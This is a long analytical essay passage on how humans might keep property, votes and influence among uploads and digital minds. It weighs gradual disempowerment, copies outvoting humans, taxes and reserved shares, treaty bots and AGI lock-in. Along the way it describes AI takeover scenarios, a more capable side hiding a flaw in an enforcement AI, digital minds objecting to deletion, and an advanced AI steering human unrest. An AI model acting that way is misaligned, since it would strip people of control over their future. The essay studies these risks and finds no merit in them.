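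The larger difficulty is finding something for humans to sell. Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans have nothing to offer, these rights "will generate no human safety". They hope that humans will keep a comparative advantage, so that hiring them could be profitable even for work that AI systems do better. In their example, a lawyer named Alice bills clients $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

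Alice hires Betty only because Alice's time is limited, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI systems can copy themselves. If Alice were an upload who cost $20,000 a year to run, or about $10 an hour, a copy of her could do the return for $5, so Betty would have to charge less.

Humans could still trade what they own. Salib and Goldstein point out that selling resources would keep the peace only until the resources had changed hands. Renting them out would last longer, but it gives the tenant little reason for peace, because an attacker who drives away a landlord keeps the land and stops paying rent, whereas one who drives away a skilled worker loses her work. Their argument therefore applies to humans who work, while those who live on rent have to depend on Hanson's argument.

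In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might stay safe for longer if they had an automatic system that would destroy valuable resources in an AI takeover. This would deter attackers even if humans were no longer useful, as long as humans could stop far more capable minds from disabling the system.

Useful people can still lose all their property. Another of their footnotes quotes the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition pursued rich merchants from converted Jewish families and took all their assets. Much as Hanson's argument predicts, this harmed other merchants too. Lenders could not recover money from a merchant in prison, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The Inquisition carried on, probably because it kept the assets while the rest of the country bore most of the losses.

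### Monks and bondholders

In a comment thread on Overcoming Bias, one side pointed out that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. The other replied that foragers survived only where farmers could not easily reach them or did not want the land. Farmers and foragers rarely lived under the same law, so their history is a poor test of Hanson's argument, and the monks of Tudor England are a better one.

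In the early 1530s England had roughly 12,000 monks, nuns and friars in a population of under three million, and their houses owned perhaps a quarter of the country's landed wealth. They prayed for the dead, gave alms and ran some hospitals, but they lived largely on rents, and their tenants could farm just as well for another landlord. In 1536 Parliament dissolved the houses with incomes below £200 a year and gave their property to Henry VIII. Abbots of larger houses sat in the House of Lords, which passed the Act. By 1540 the larger houses had been dissolved too, and in 1547 Parliament took the endowments that paid priests to say masses for the dead.

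The abbots would have done well to heed Hanson's argument, since they let the Crown rob others and then lost their own property. But the seizures were largely limited to Church property. Many lay landlords bought monastic land from the Crown, and their families kept it for centuries. When Queen Mary restored Catholicism in the 1550s, Parliament protected the buyers' ownership. The line between Church and lay property was clear enough that lay landowners could profit from the seizures without much fear of losing their own land.

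Support from friends and neighbours did not save the monks either. Tens of thousands of people in northern England rebelled in 1536, partly to defend the monasteries. Henry VIII made them promises, and executed their leaders after the rebels had gone home. Most monks in the houses that surrendered after the rebellion lost their property and influence, but they received modest pensions for life, which the Crown generally paid. Digital minds who took over a vast economy could support every human for a much smaller share of their wealth.

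The owners of consols did better, at least on paper. These were British government bonds with no repayment date, first issued in the 1750s. The holders did nothing but collect interest, which governments kept paying through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars, until the Treasury bought back the last of the bonds in 2015. Britain needed to keep borrowing, and it would have struggled to find new lenders if it had cheated the old ones. Consols therefore illustrate Hanson's hope that the powerful will keep their promises to idle people because they rely on the same promises themselves.

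However, the interest on consols was a fixed sum in pounds, and British prices rose about a hundredfold between 1914 and 2015. Consols held throughout that period lost about 99 per cent of their purchasing power, although the government never missed a payment. A reader of Hanson's reply to Chalmers on Overcoming Bias warned that "a little bit of hyperinflation" could do the same to the wealth humans bring into a digital economy.

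Shares and land would hold their value better than bonds, but the same reader described a danger that no choice of investments would avoid. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so 100 trillion AI systems might vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They could offer to subsidise oxygen for everyone alive who still needed it and charge later generations the market price. Ten billion humans would lose that vote by ten thousand to one, while keeping all their shares and land.

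## Losing political and cultural influence without being attacked

The vote over oxygen would be legal. Humans could also lose their influence legally, long before any digital mind had a vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) and later presented the paper at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. As a position paper, it argues for a view and contains no experiment.

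People deliberately use tools such as voting, shopping and protest to make states, markets and cultures serve them. Kulveit and colleagues add a less obvious reason these systems have served people: none of them could run without people. A king who let his peasants starve would soon have no taxes and no army. If AI systems supply the labour and the thinking, that reason disappears. Voting and protest would also lose force, because governments listen to voters partly because they need voters' work and cooperation. All of this could happen without a hostile AI system, if AI systems did each job better or more cheaply than a person.

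### What people supply now

In the economy, people supply work, decisions and demand. Suppose a car plant employs 5,000 people in a town with three bakeries. The workers spend some of their wages on bread, which keeps the bakers in business. When robots take over the plant, it buys chips and electricity instead of paying wages, two of the bakeries close, and a data centre takes the land. Nobody wanted fewer bakeries, but the plant's need for workers no longer shapes what the town produces.

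People would also make fewer of the decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario set around 2049 in which AI systems choose suppliers and investments in microseconds, while industries that serve humans run short of capital. Governments rush to help whenever one of these industries visibly collapses, but they ignore the slow decline behind the collapses.

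The podcaster Rob Wiblin raised an objection with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. If humans own the AI systems, Wiblin said, the profits come back to humans. Duvenaud agreed that protections for human ownership were worth setting up. Human owners would still face the difficulties of relying on other minds to do the work and enforce the law.

States need taxes, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys. In 1918, after conscripting more than two million men, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to many women over 30. In Leipzig in October 1989, some 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces sent to stop them held their fire. An automated police force might have fired, and a government funded by taxes on data centres would not need the marchers' labour. Duvenaud told Wiblin that liberal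 democracy is a historical "aberration". It may have lasted as long as it has because modern states needed educated, willing citizens.

Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't depend on its people's taxes. Most Saudi citizens live fairly comfortably, and many have government jobs, but they cannot elect a national legislature. This supports the claim that such a state can keep its people comfortable without giving them a say. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further. It compares a future state living on AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

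Norway is the usual counterexample. It found oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and it has remained one. Existing institutions can apparently survive a large influx of easy revenue. But most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so Norway's experience doesn't show what would happen if the state needed neither their work nor their taxes.

Elections might also continue without deciding much. In the 2049 scenario, people still vote, but AI systems have already settled the important questions in technical terms that no voter or minister can follow. The opposition can't work out what to oppose, even though nobody censors it.

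People write the songs, report the news, teach children how to behave, and decide which songs and customs to pass on, which puts a rough limit on how harmful a culture can become. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have a handful today. Tom Davidson's post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly sceptical of Kulveit's paper, but he calls this argument about culture "a great point". Cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but this constraint would no longer apply once AI made human labour obsolete.

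If AI systems wrote most of what people read and provided much of their company, an idea could spread widely while ruining the people who held it. A companion program that kept a lonely man indoors for years would score well on its maker's measure of engagement. In the past, his employer and friends would have had reasons to get him out of the house, but in an automated economy he would have no employer, and his friends may have AI companions of their own.

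### How failure in one system weakens the others

People who do badly in one system can now appeal to another. Workers whose wages fall can vote for redistribution, and citizens whose government ignores them can strike or write a novel that changes public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the economy, the state and culture could all fail people together. Companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying, and the government would then write rules that sped up automation. If those companies' AI systems wrote most of the articles about the rules, voters might come to see handing over more decisions to AI as progress.

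*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in this chain because people get from it the values with which they govern the state and the economy. It claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the evidence is weaker than the claim. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months, and their political attitudes hardly changed. The experiment could have missed an effect on society as a whole, since the users' friends still had the ordinary feed, but it gives no support to the idea that recommendation algorithms alone can capture a culture.

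Davidson doubts that the chain would start. He argues that if humans stayed much richer than AI systems, they could pay for a culture that suited them. He thinks the story is convincing only if AI systems have bad goals or a small group of humans takes power from the rest, because otherwise political leaders with honest AI advisers would see what was happening and correct it.

Kulveit replies that money doesn't guarantee cultural influence, because culture determines much of what rich people want. French aristocrats read Voltaire, who had far less power than they did, and some of them came to share his low opinion of their privileges. A reader of the exchange replied that witty writers were scarce in the eighteenth century but would not be in future. If a small budget can produce writing about as engaging as writing can get, human-friendly material might still compete with a much larger volume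 of material that isn't human-friendly. This seems a real protection, but only for people who would still prefer the human-friendly material.

Kulveit argues that the AI systems inside a government would serve the institution more than the person at its head. Similarly, Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't set the rates or decide how the money is spent. Davidson asks why the people in charge wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. Perhaps they would, but each would be reluctant to give up the advantages of automation while rivals kept them.

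*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes letting AI systems operate through a kind of corporation, gives a simpler reply. It argues that humans will be able to remedy any loss of political influence through politics, because they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes that votes will still influence governments that don't need the voters, and that only humans will vote.

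### Giving power away out of moral concern

Lucius Caviola, who studies how people think about digital minds, describes how humans could give up their influence because they believe it is right. He distinguishes willing servants, which would be content to be property, from self-determining minds, which would object to deletion and want pay, freedom and eventually a vote. Uploads would be self-determining because they would want what their originals wanted.

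Companies might build self-determining AI systems too, because customers may find friendship with a servant hollow. A replica of someone's dead mother that didn't mind being switched off would not be much like her. Some people might object to willing servants on principle, as they would to breeding humans who enjoyed slavery. An AI system might also come to want independence as a side effect of pursuing long, complicated tasks.

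Digital minds could then gain rights in several ways, and those rights would be hard to withdraw once granted. Voters might decide that denying them rights was a form of slavery. A court might rule that an existing law about persons covered some digital minds, before any parliament had debated the question. Governments might find it convenient to let AI systems own property, as companies do.

The digital minds in this scenario could care about justice, family and the arts as much as humans do, and still vote differently from them on how much land to use for farms and how much for power stations. Humans might still own capable, obedient AI systems, but these would earn them income without giving them votes.

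Caviola cites forecasts from a survey he ran with the philosopher Bradford Saad, reported in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025). In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Respondents answered most questions about society on the assumption that the first computer capable of subjective experience would be an AI system built by 2040. They expected that within ten years of its creation, roughly half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for such minds, and about a third would support wider civil rights.

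The forecast is only modest evidence for Caviola's scenario, because a third of the public could not win a referendum. But support might reach a majority in some countries, and a court ruling doesn't need one. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who already took digital minds seriously. In surveys, ordinary people are sceptical that even an exact emulation of a brain could be conscious. Caviola is very unsure how plausible his scenario is.

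### One vote for each mind

Suppose a country with 10 million human voters gives the vote to 1,000 digital minds, who then double their number every month by copying themselves.

| Months after the law passes | Digital voters | Human share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 9 | 512,000 | 95% |
| 14 | 16.4 million | 38% |
| 20 | 1.05 billion | 1% |

Humans would lose their majority in the fourteenth month, probably before the next general election. They would lose control of close decisions sooner. If humans split 52 to 48 on a question, 400,000 votes separate the two sides, and by the ninth month the digital voters could reverse the result. The digital voters might well vote together, because copies of one mind start out with the same opinions.

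Copies could also swing an election without a lasting rise in population. If an upload costs $20,000 a year to run, as in the example of the lawyers, running it for an hour costs about $2.30. A candidate's supporter could make 500,000 copies of herself on election day and run each one only for the hour it takes to vote, for a little over $1.1 million.

The shortage of computing power that would hold back uploaded workers would also prevent this at first, so the example works only if chips become much cheaper or AI systems need less computing power.

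Lawmakers could try to write voting rules that stop copies from outvoting everyone else, but they would first have to decide what counts as one mind. Giving one vote to each original would leave a copy with no vote of its own, even if it had lived apart from the original for decades. If new copies had to wait 18 years to vote, as human children do, a copy running 1,000 times faster than a human would wait 18,000 subjective years.

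### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would give way so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises Kulveit's scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many small harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Both rely on positive feedback, where each loss makes the next one more likely. He finds that they leave out negative feedback, where a loss provokes a reaction that slows or reverses the process. He blames this on technological determinism, the assumption that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. People in these scenarios mostly watch, but he thinks they would organise and fight.

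They would react to what they believed was happening, whether or not they were right. Depositors who think a bank is about to fail will withdraw their money and make it fail. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may turn on AI companies even if bad management was the cause.

Such beliefs matter politically once organisations give people a shared aim. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. His recent examples include hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI systems by poisoning their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did. He imagines politics dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI,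 and radicals who want to stop it.

Human psychology could strengthen either opposition to AI systems or support for them. According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom become determined to get it back, so an AI system that watches and advises them all day might provoke a rebellion. But people also grow attached to whatever comforts them. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Those children might grow up to campaign for AI systems.

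Countries would also react differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Communist Party tightly controls how Chinese companies use AI. Early decisions can bind a country for a long time, as Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 did for the width of its railway tracks. So Jedlička thinks a "global and permanent" loss of influence is less likely than a mixture of outcomes.

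Jedlička thinks the reaction might come before the technology. Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which AI advances so far that it transforms the world. His "social singularity" is a point at which the expectation of that change disrupts politics enough to redirect AI development. If that happened, predictions of disempowerment could help to prevent it.

Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and that events might follow Kulveit's scenario for a long time before any unrest. In a footnote, he adds that a sufficiently advanced AI system might foresee unrest and steer it.

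People have usually resisted successfully by withholding things that AI would replace. The Hollywood writers struck for 148 days and won limits on the use of AI because the studios had no other good source of scripts. Mill owners, by contrast, found other workers to replace the Luddites and run the machines, while the government sent about 12,000 soldiers and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. If AI systems could both write the scripts and police the picket line, a strike would cost the studios very little. Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to contain a revolt. Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could still defend themselves against the others.

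Despite this answer, Jedlička's point about timing is still strong. Layoffs would be among the first signs of trouble, and would begin while most people still had jobs and governments still needed their taxes. The fight he expects would therefore probably start early, when humans had the most bargaining power. A smooth decline looks unlikely, but people who lost that first fight might not get another chance.

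### When a loss becomes permanent

English kings lost their power even though they fought to keep it. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649 and abolished the monarchy, but it returned in 1660 under Charles II. Later monarchs lost their influence more slowly, largely because they needed Parliament's money. None has refused to approve a bill since 1708, although the King still legally could.

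*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a paper on the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe, proposes a test that would separate these cases. Humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the long-term future and have no realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone doesn't meet the test, since people may still be able to overrule an AI system, replace it or change the rules it works under. A loss that lasts a long time isn't necessarily permanent either, so anyone who claims permanence has to explain why every means of regaining influence would remain unavailable.

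Sienicki and Sienicki therefore keep two quantities apart. One is how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other, Q, is the probability that people will keep their influence or eventually regain it, given some hazardous process:

probability of permanent loss = 1 − Q

A country under foreign occupation may have influence close to 0 but a high Q if its allies are winning the war. Gradual disempowerment could produce the opposite combination. Suppose a tax office lets an AI system assess every return. In the first year, the staff could take the work back within weeks. After 30 years, everyone who knew how to do it has retired, and the tax code has grown too long for a person to read because only software needs to read it. The minister can still order the system switched off, but the state would then have no revenue. Q may have been falling for decades while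 the minister's formal powers stayed the same.

Most measurements made by late 2026 concern how much people delegate to AI. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits was unchanged at 37 per cent. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but saw no widespread displacement. On personal decisions, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations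 with Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against those values, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. The paper doesn't count deference to an AI system as disempowerment unless it has such effects. These figures suggest that delegation is growing quickly in a few places and has changed much less elsewhere. They are consistent with the first step of Kulveit's argument, but they don't measure whether people could take the work back, so they cannot show that a loss of influence would be permanent.

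The country that gave each digital mind a vote comes closer to failing the test of recovery. Once humans cast only 1 per cent of the votes, they cannot repeal the law that gave digital minds the vote. To regain some power, they would need the majority to give it back, which majorities occasionally do. For example, the Sámi make up roughly 1 per cent of Norway's population, and in 1989, after years of protest that included a campaign against a dam, they got their own elected parliament, though its powers are mostly advisory.

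## Arrangements that could protect human interests

Norway's Sámi had to wait until the majority chose to be generous. Biological humans could avoid depending on such generosity by settling terms early, while they still cast all the votes, own nearly everything and control the police. Proposals range from a tax on uploads to a treaty that leaves the Earth to humans. Each addresses only some threats, and nearly all need someone powerful and willing to enforce them.

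### Taxing copies to pay the people they replace

In Extropy, Hanson proposed making up for lost wages by taxing uploads and their copies and giving the money to whoever would otherwise lose out. He expected the tax to slow the growth of total wealth, but he thought wealth would still grow faster than if nobody had uploaded.

The example of the contract lawyers shows how much such a tax could raise. Clients spent $200 million a year, and copying stopped at 10,000 copies, when the wage had fallen to the $20,000 it cost to run one. If the government charges $6,667 a year for each copy, copying stops at 7,500 copies, when the wage is $26,667 and just covers the running cost and the tax. The tax raises $50 million a year, which gives each of the 1,000 human lawyers $50,000, a quarter of what they used to earn but enough to live on.

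Hanson worried that politicians would struggle to identify the losers. A lawyer whose practice has closed is easy to find, but a student who would have become a lawyer has lost nearly as much and can't prove it. In 1962 the United States promised help to workers who lost their jobs because of tariff cuts. They had to show that the cuts had caused their job losses, and officials approved no claims until 1969.

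The copies could also move abroad as fast as a network can carry their files, so a neighbouring country without the tax would soon do the legal work for $20,000. Like a tax on capital, this one would have to be worldwide. It might also be unpopular with the copies, who would each keep $20,000 while each human received $50,000. Hanson advised against especially heavy taxes on uploads, and a tax of a third of running costs would probably feel heavy.

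### Reserving a share for humans

Paying everyone the same basic income would remove the need to identify who has lost out, but it only works if the number of claimants stays fairly stable. In the country of 10 million humans where digital minds doubled every month, an income of $20,000 each costs $200 billion a year at the start. After 20 months there are more than a billion digital minds, and if they qualify too, the same budget pays each recipient $189 a year. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that distributing the money by how much good it does would be no better for humans, since a sum that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

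Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider setting a share aside for humans. They compare giving all the world's resources to humans, giving them all to "super-beneficiaries" (digital minds that derive far more well-being than humans from the same resources), and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should find this split about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything themselves, because the economy would be so much larger.

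How rich a small share would make people depends on when they receive it. If the number of humans stays the same:

average human income compared with today = human share × size of the economy compared with today

| Size of the economy compared with today | Human share that matches today's average income | Time to get there, doubling every 18 months | Time to get there, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
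| 10 times | 10% | 5 years | 3 months |
| 100 times | 1% | 10 years | 7 months |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | 20 years | 13 months |
| 1 million times | 0.0001% | 30 years | 20 months |

If the economy doubled every 18 months, a 0.01 per cent share of its income would leave people destitute in year five, with a thousandth of today's average income. By year thirty, the same share would make them a hundred times richer than now. A workable guarantee would have to start with a high share and lower it as the economy grew.

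Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest some minimums for what people should receive. They think the case is strongest for giving everybody a fantastically good life, and weaker for giving each person a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, or humanity as a whole about 10 per cent. Even a quadrillionth each would be generous. If the accessible universe contains five billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, everyone would get about 500,000 stars, though eight billion people would together receive only 0.0008 per cent of the total.

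Digital minds would have to keep contributing, rather than hand humans their share once, because humans who spent their returns would otherwise fall behind digital minds who saved. If the human share were 0.01 per cent, an upload living on $20,000 a year would pay $2 a year. Digital minds would also be less tempted to rob humans, since seizing the whole share would make them only 0.01 per cent richer.

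The guarantee could still fail if the things humans need became scarce. Farms cover more than 40 per cent of the world's habitable land. If digital minds wanted that land for power stations, humans with 0.01 per cent of all income might be unable to afford enough of it to grow their food, even if they could afford almost anything else. It would be safer to reserve land, water and air for humans, as well as money.

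### Keeping the Earth

Caviola has speculated that humans could govern the whole Earth while digital minds govern the rest of the accessible universe. Digital minds could visit, work and trade on Earth, as foreigners do in most countries, but they couldn't vote there, so however many of them lived elsewhere, they would have no say over matters such as the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere.

Separation would be difficult because digital minds would begin on Earth, where the chips and power stations are, and fast minds need to stay close to each other to work together. Somebody would have to move them out or draw borders around the data centres. If a woman uploaded and her brother did not, she would become a foreigner in her own town. Separation would also weaken the everyday ties that Hanson relies on to keep the peace.

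Even a clean separation might not stay peaceful. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a society that captured the rest would have roughly two billion times as much solar energy as one confined to Earth. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space could quickly dwarf one without it and then easily coerce the smaller society. They want governments to supplement the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming territory in space, before a race for resources in space begins.

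Powerful countries have often broken promises to reserve land for weaker peoples. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $106 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. Digital minds may have no use for gold, but Caviola thinks they could come to see humans as a small nation that uses vast resources very inefficiently.

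### Limiting copies and sharing votes

Humans would need borders less if digital minds could not multiply freely or outvote everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom look for fair restrictions by asking what people would do if humans could reproduce as easily as software. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Without limits on its use, irresponsible parents would soon bankrupt any welfare system. A government might require parents to deposit a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits to have children. If people could duplicate themselves, it might also make them share one vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans would accept such rules for themselves, it may be acceptable to apply them to digital minds.

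In the country that enfranchised 1,000 digital minds, vote-sharing would limit them and all their copies to 1,000 votes in total. After 20 months each copy would have about a millionth of a vote, and humans would still have 99.99 per cent of the votes. A bond would make it harder for the candidate's supporter to make 500,000 copies of herself for an hour on election day. If she had to deposit a year's running costs for each copy, she would need $10 billion instead of $1.1 million.

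Making copies share a single vote with their original would not stop a company from gaining votes by separately training a million AI systems loyal to it, because none of them would be a copy of another. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either give up "one person, one vote" in its present form or regulate the making of minds.

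*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that the propositions seem to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its basic concepts would not survive. For example, officials need to know how many persons there are before they can divide votes among them, and they might not be able to tell if minds could merge, split or exist for only an hour.

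Inspectors would also have to know what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would look at everything, report only whether it had found a crime, and discard its memory of the visit. Its source code could be public so that anyone could check how it worked. A few illegal copies might still escape notice, but a billion would use too much electricity to hide easily. The larger risk is that a government would choose not to look because it benefited from the extra workers or voters.

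### Fast delegates and enhanced humans

A fast digital delegate could negotiate for the landowner by the river when talks move a thousand times faster than he thinks. Votes and money would not help him follow such talks himself. Running the delegate for a year would cost $20 million, but he would need it only during the talks. Ten minutes would cost about $380, and a night about $18,000.

During that night the delegate would live through eleven months, mostly among other fast minds, and its idea of what the landowner wants might change. The landowner could start each day with a copy of a version he had already tested, but it would have to learn about the talks again while his opponents kept all their experience. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a less drastic safeguard for digital minds in general, which is to have an earlier saved version approve or veto later changes.

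They also expect that people will eventually be able to engineer and inspect an agent's motives closely enough to make it very loyal. The landowner probably couldn't do that himself, so he would have to trust an engineer who could. A conscious delegate would also raise a moral problem. Bostrom and Shulman say a mind capable of informed consent should not work without giving it, and that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard. An AI system with no welfare of its own would be a less troubling delegate than an upload.

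A loyal delegate would preserve some of the landowner's influence, because what it bargained for would depend on what he wanted. But it would only let him bargain faster. If he owned a thousandth of the riverbank, he would still have little to bargain with. The delegate would also have to guess his views on questions he had never considered.

He might prefer to become faster himself. Hanson imagined biological brains "wrapped in lots of artificial extras", such as computer agents and local stores of information. These could make people much more productive, but the brain would still hold them back:

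greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the thinking that stays in the brain

If a tenth of the steps in a person's thinking stayed in the brain, and machines did the rest instantly, the person would think at most ten times faster. Someone who thought 1,000 times faster could keep at most a thousandth of the steps in the brain, and it would be hard to call that person still biological. Bostrom and Shulman write that advanced AI could give humans perfect health, very long lives and better thinking, but they mention enormous gains in mental speed only for humans who upload.

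Smaller improvements could still help people judge what others are doing. An enhanced shareholder might be able to tell a safe design for a new mind from a dangerous one. But genetic enhancement of children would take a generation to have much effect, and none of these methods would let humans multiply like software. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that radical changes to human psychology could destroy a person's identity, or parts of human nature that people value.

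### Delaying or forbidding uploads

Hanson thought a ban on uploading would only postpone competition between humans and uploads. Without a world government or a strong agreement between countries, somebody would develop uploading in a country that allowed it. Even a world government might miss people who did it secretly and hid the evidence with cryptography.

Countries can sometimes refuse a technology for a long time. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person in the 30 years since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. But a cloned human would be a baby with no special value to an employer, while a skilled upload would be worth a fortune to the first country that allowed copying.

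Hanson also argued that delay would make the change more sudden, because the supporting technologies would keep improving in the meantime. By the estimates in the 2026 memo on LessWrong, computing power that doubled every year would take 22 years to grow from enough for 2,000 uploads to enough for eight billion. If uploading became possible now, governments could adjust their laws as the number of uploads grew. If a ban held for those 22 years and then failed, the first upload could have eight billion copies as soon as the computers' owners made room for them. Hanson thought such a sudden change would bring a greater risk of war and social unrest. The change would also be more unequal, since the first people to upload could fill most jobs before anyone else uploaded.

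This is a good argument against banning uploads while chips keep improving. It is much weaker against a delay that also limits computing power, since there would then be little spare hardware when the first upload arrived. It also leaves out what people could do with the extra time. A 20-year delay would be worth a somewhat more sudden transition if governments used it to spread ownership and agree on rules for copying, but not if they did nothing. If a ban applied only to uploads, though, AI systems could keep multiplying, and the ban would exclude the digital minds most likely to have human friends.

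### Who would uphold the rules

Someone has to collect taxes, enforce limits on copying, and guard borders. If digital minds did these jobs, as they probably would in a fast economy, humans would depend on the goodwill of the group whose power the rules were meant to limit.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will pass that wish on to the minds they design. They compare humans in such a world to other minorities that people protect at some expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

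Building loyalty into digital minds looks similar to engineering children's genes to make them respect their elders, which many people would object to. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Parents can leave a child's character to nature, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so they may as well choose good ones. An engineered child might also suppress other desires to obey, whereas a digital mind could perhaps want to protect humans without any inner conflict. Both points are stronger for AI systems than for uploads, because an upload already has the preferences of the person it was copied from, and someone would have to overwrite them.

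Humans and digital minds could also agree on a "treaty bot", Bostrom and Shulman's term for an AI system that enforces an agreement. If both sides built it together, the more capable side might hide a flaw that the other could not find. The less capable side could instead design it and let the more capable side inspect it, but the less capable side might be unable to build one that is good enough. Both problems grow worse as the gap in ability widens, so humans would do best to build the treaty bot early.

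### Making a settlement last

An early settlement is useful only if it lasts. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that it could. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

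In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how an AGI might enforce a constitution. The founders would train the AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. They would give it authority over the police and the army, which would also be AI systems loyal to the constitution, and store copies of the AGI in many places. As the working versions learned and changed, officials could run the original and check whether it still agreed with the working versions. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

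Past institutions lacked these protections. Their founders died, their guards changed sides, and later generations reinterpreted their rules. Digital storage can nearly eliminate accidental changes by keeping several copies of a file and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage at some point, the majority of three copies will be wrong there about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. Several versions of an AGI with slightly different experiences could similarly vote on each decision, which could correct random drift in their values but would not help if they all drifted in the same direction.

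Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that anyone can give an AGI exactly the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do, or prevent every kind of drift. They claim that such an institution is feasible, but not that people are likely to build one.

The settlement would only need to be stable for a few decades at first, and humans could extend it as they learned more. Even this would require far more stability than any state has had. If digital minds running 1,000 times faster than humans had a war or revolution once in every century they experienced, a human would live through ten a year. For humans to have a 90 per cent chance of 80 years without one, such events would have to become about 7,600 times rarer.

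Karnofsky thinks digital societies could be stable enough to protect human rights forever, or to keep a dictator in power forever, though in *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his own discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy". Hanson doubts that such stability could last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he wrote that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. A billion years of protection would probably be enough for humans who wanted a safe place to live.

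The power such an institution would need is a more pressing worry. Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would set it up, and that it could stop anyone from building a rival or leaving to settle space. It would be stronger than any government in history, and the people who wrote its instructions might write them for their own benefit.

Honest founders could also make mistakes. The United States Constitution shielded three things from amendment. It protected the import of slaves and a rule about direct taxes until 1808, and it still guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents to lose it. As a result, fewer than 600,000 people in Wyoming elect as many senators as 39 million in California. If an AGI had been enforcing everything the founders believed in 1787, slavery might still be legal.

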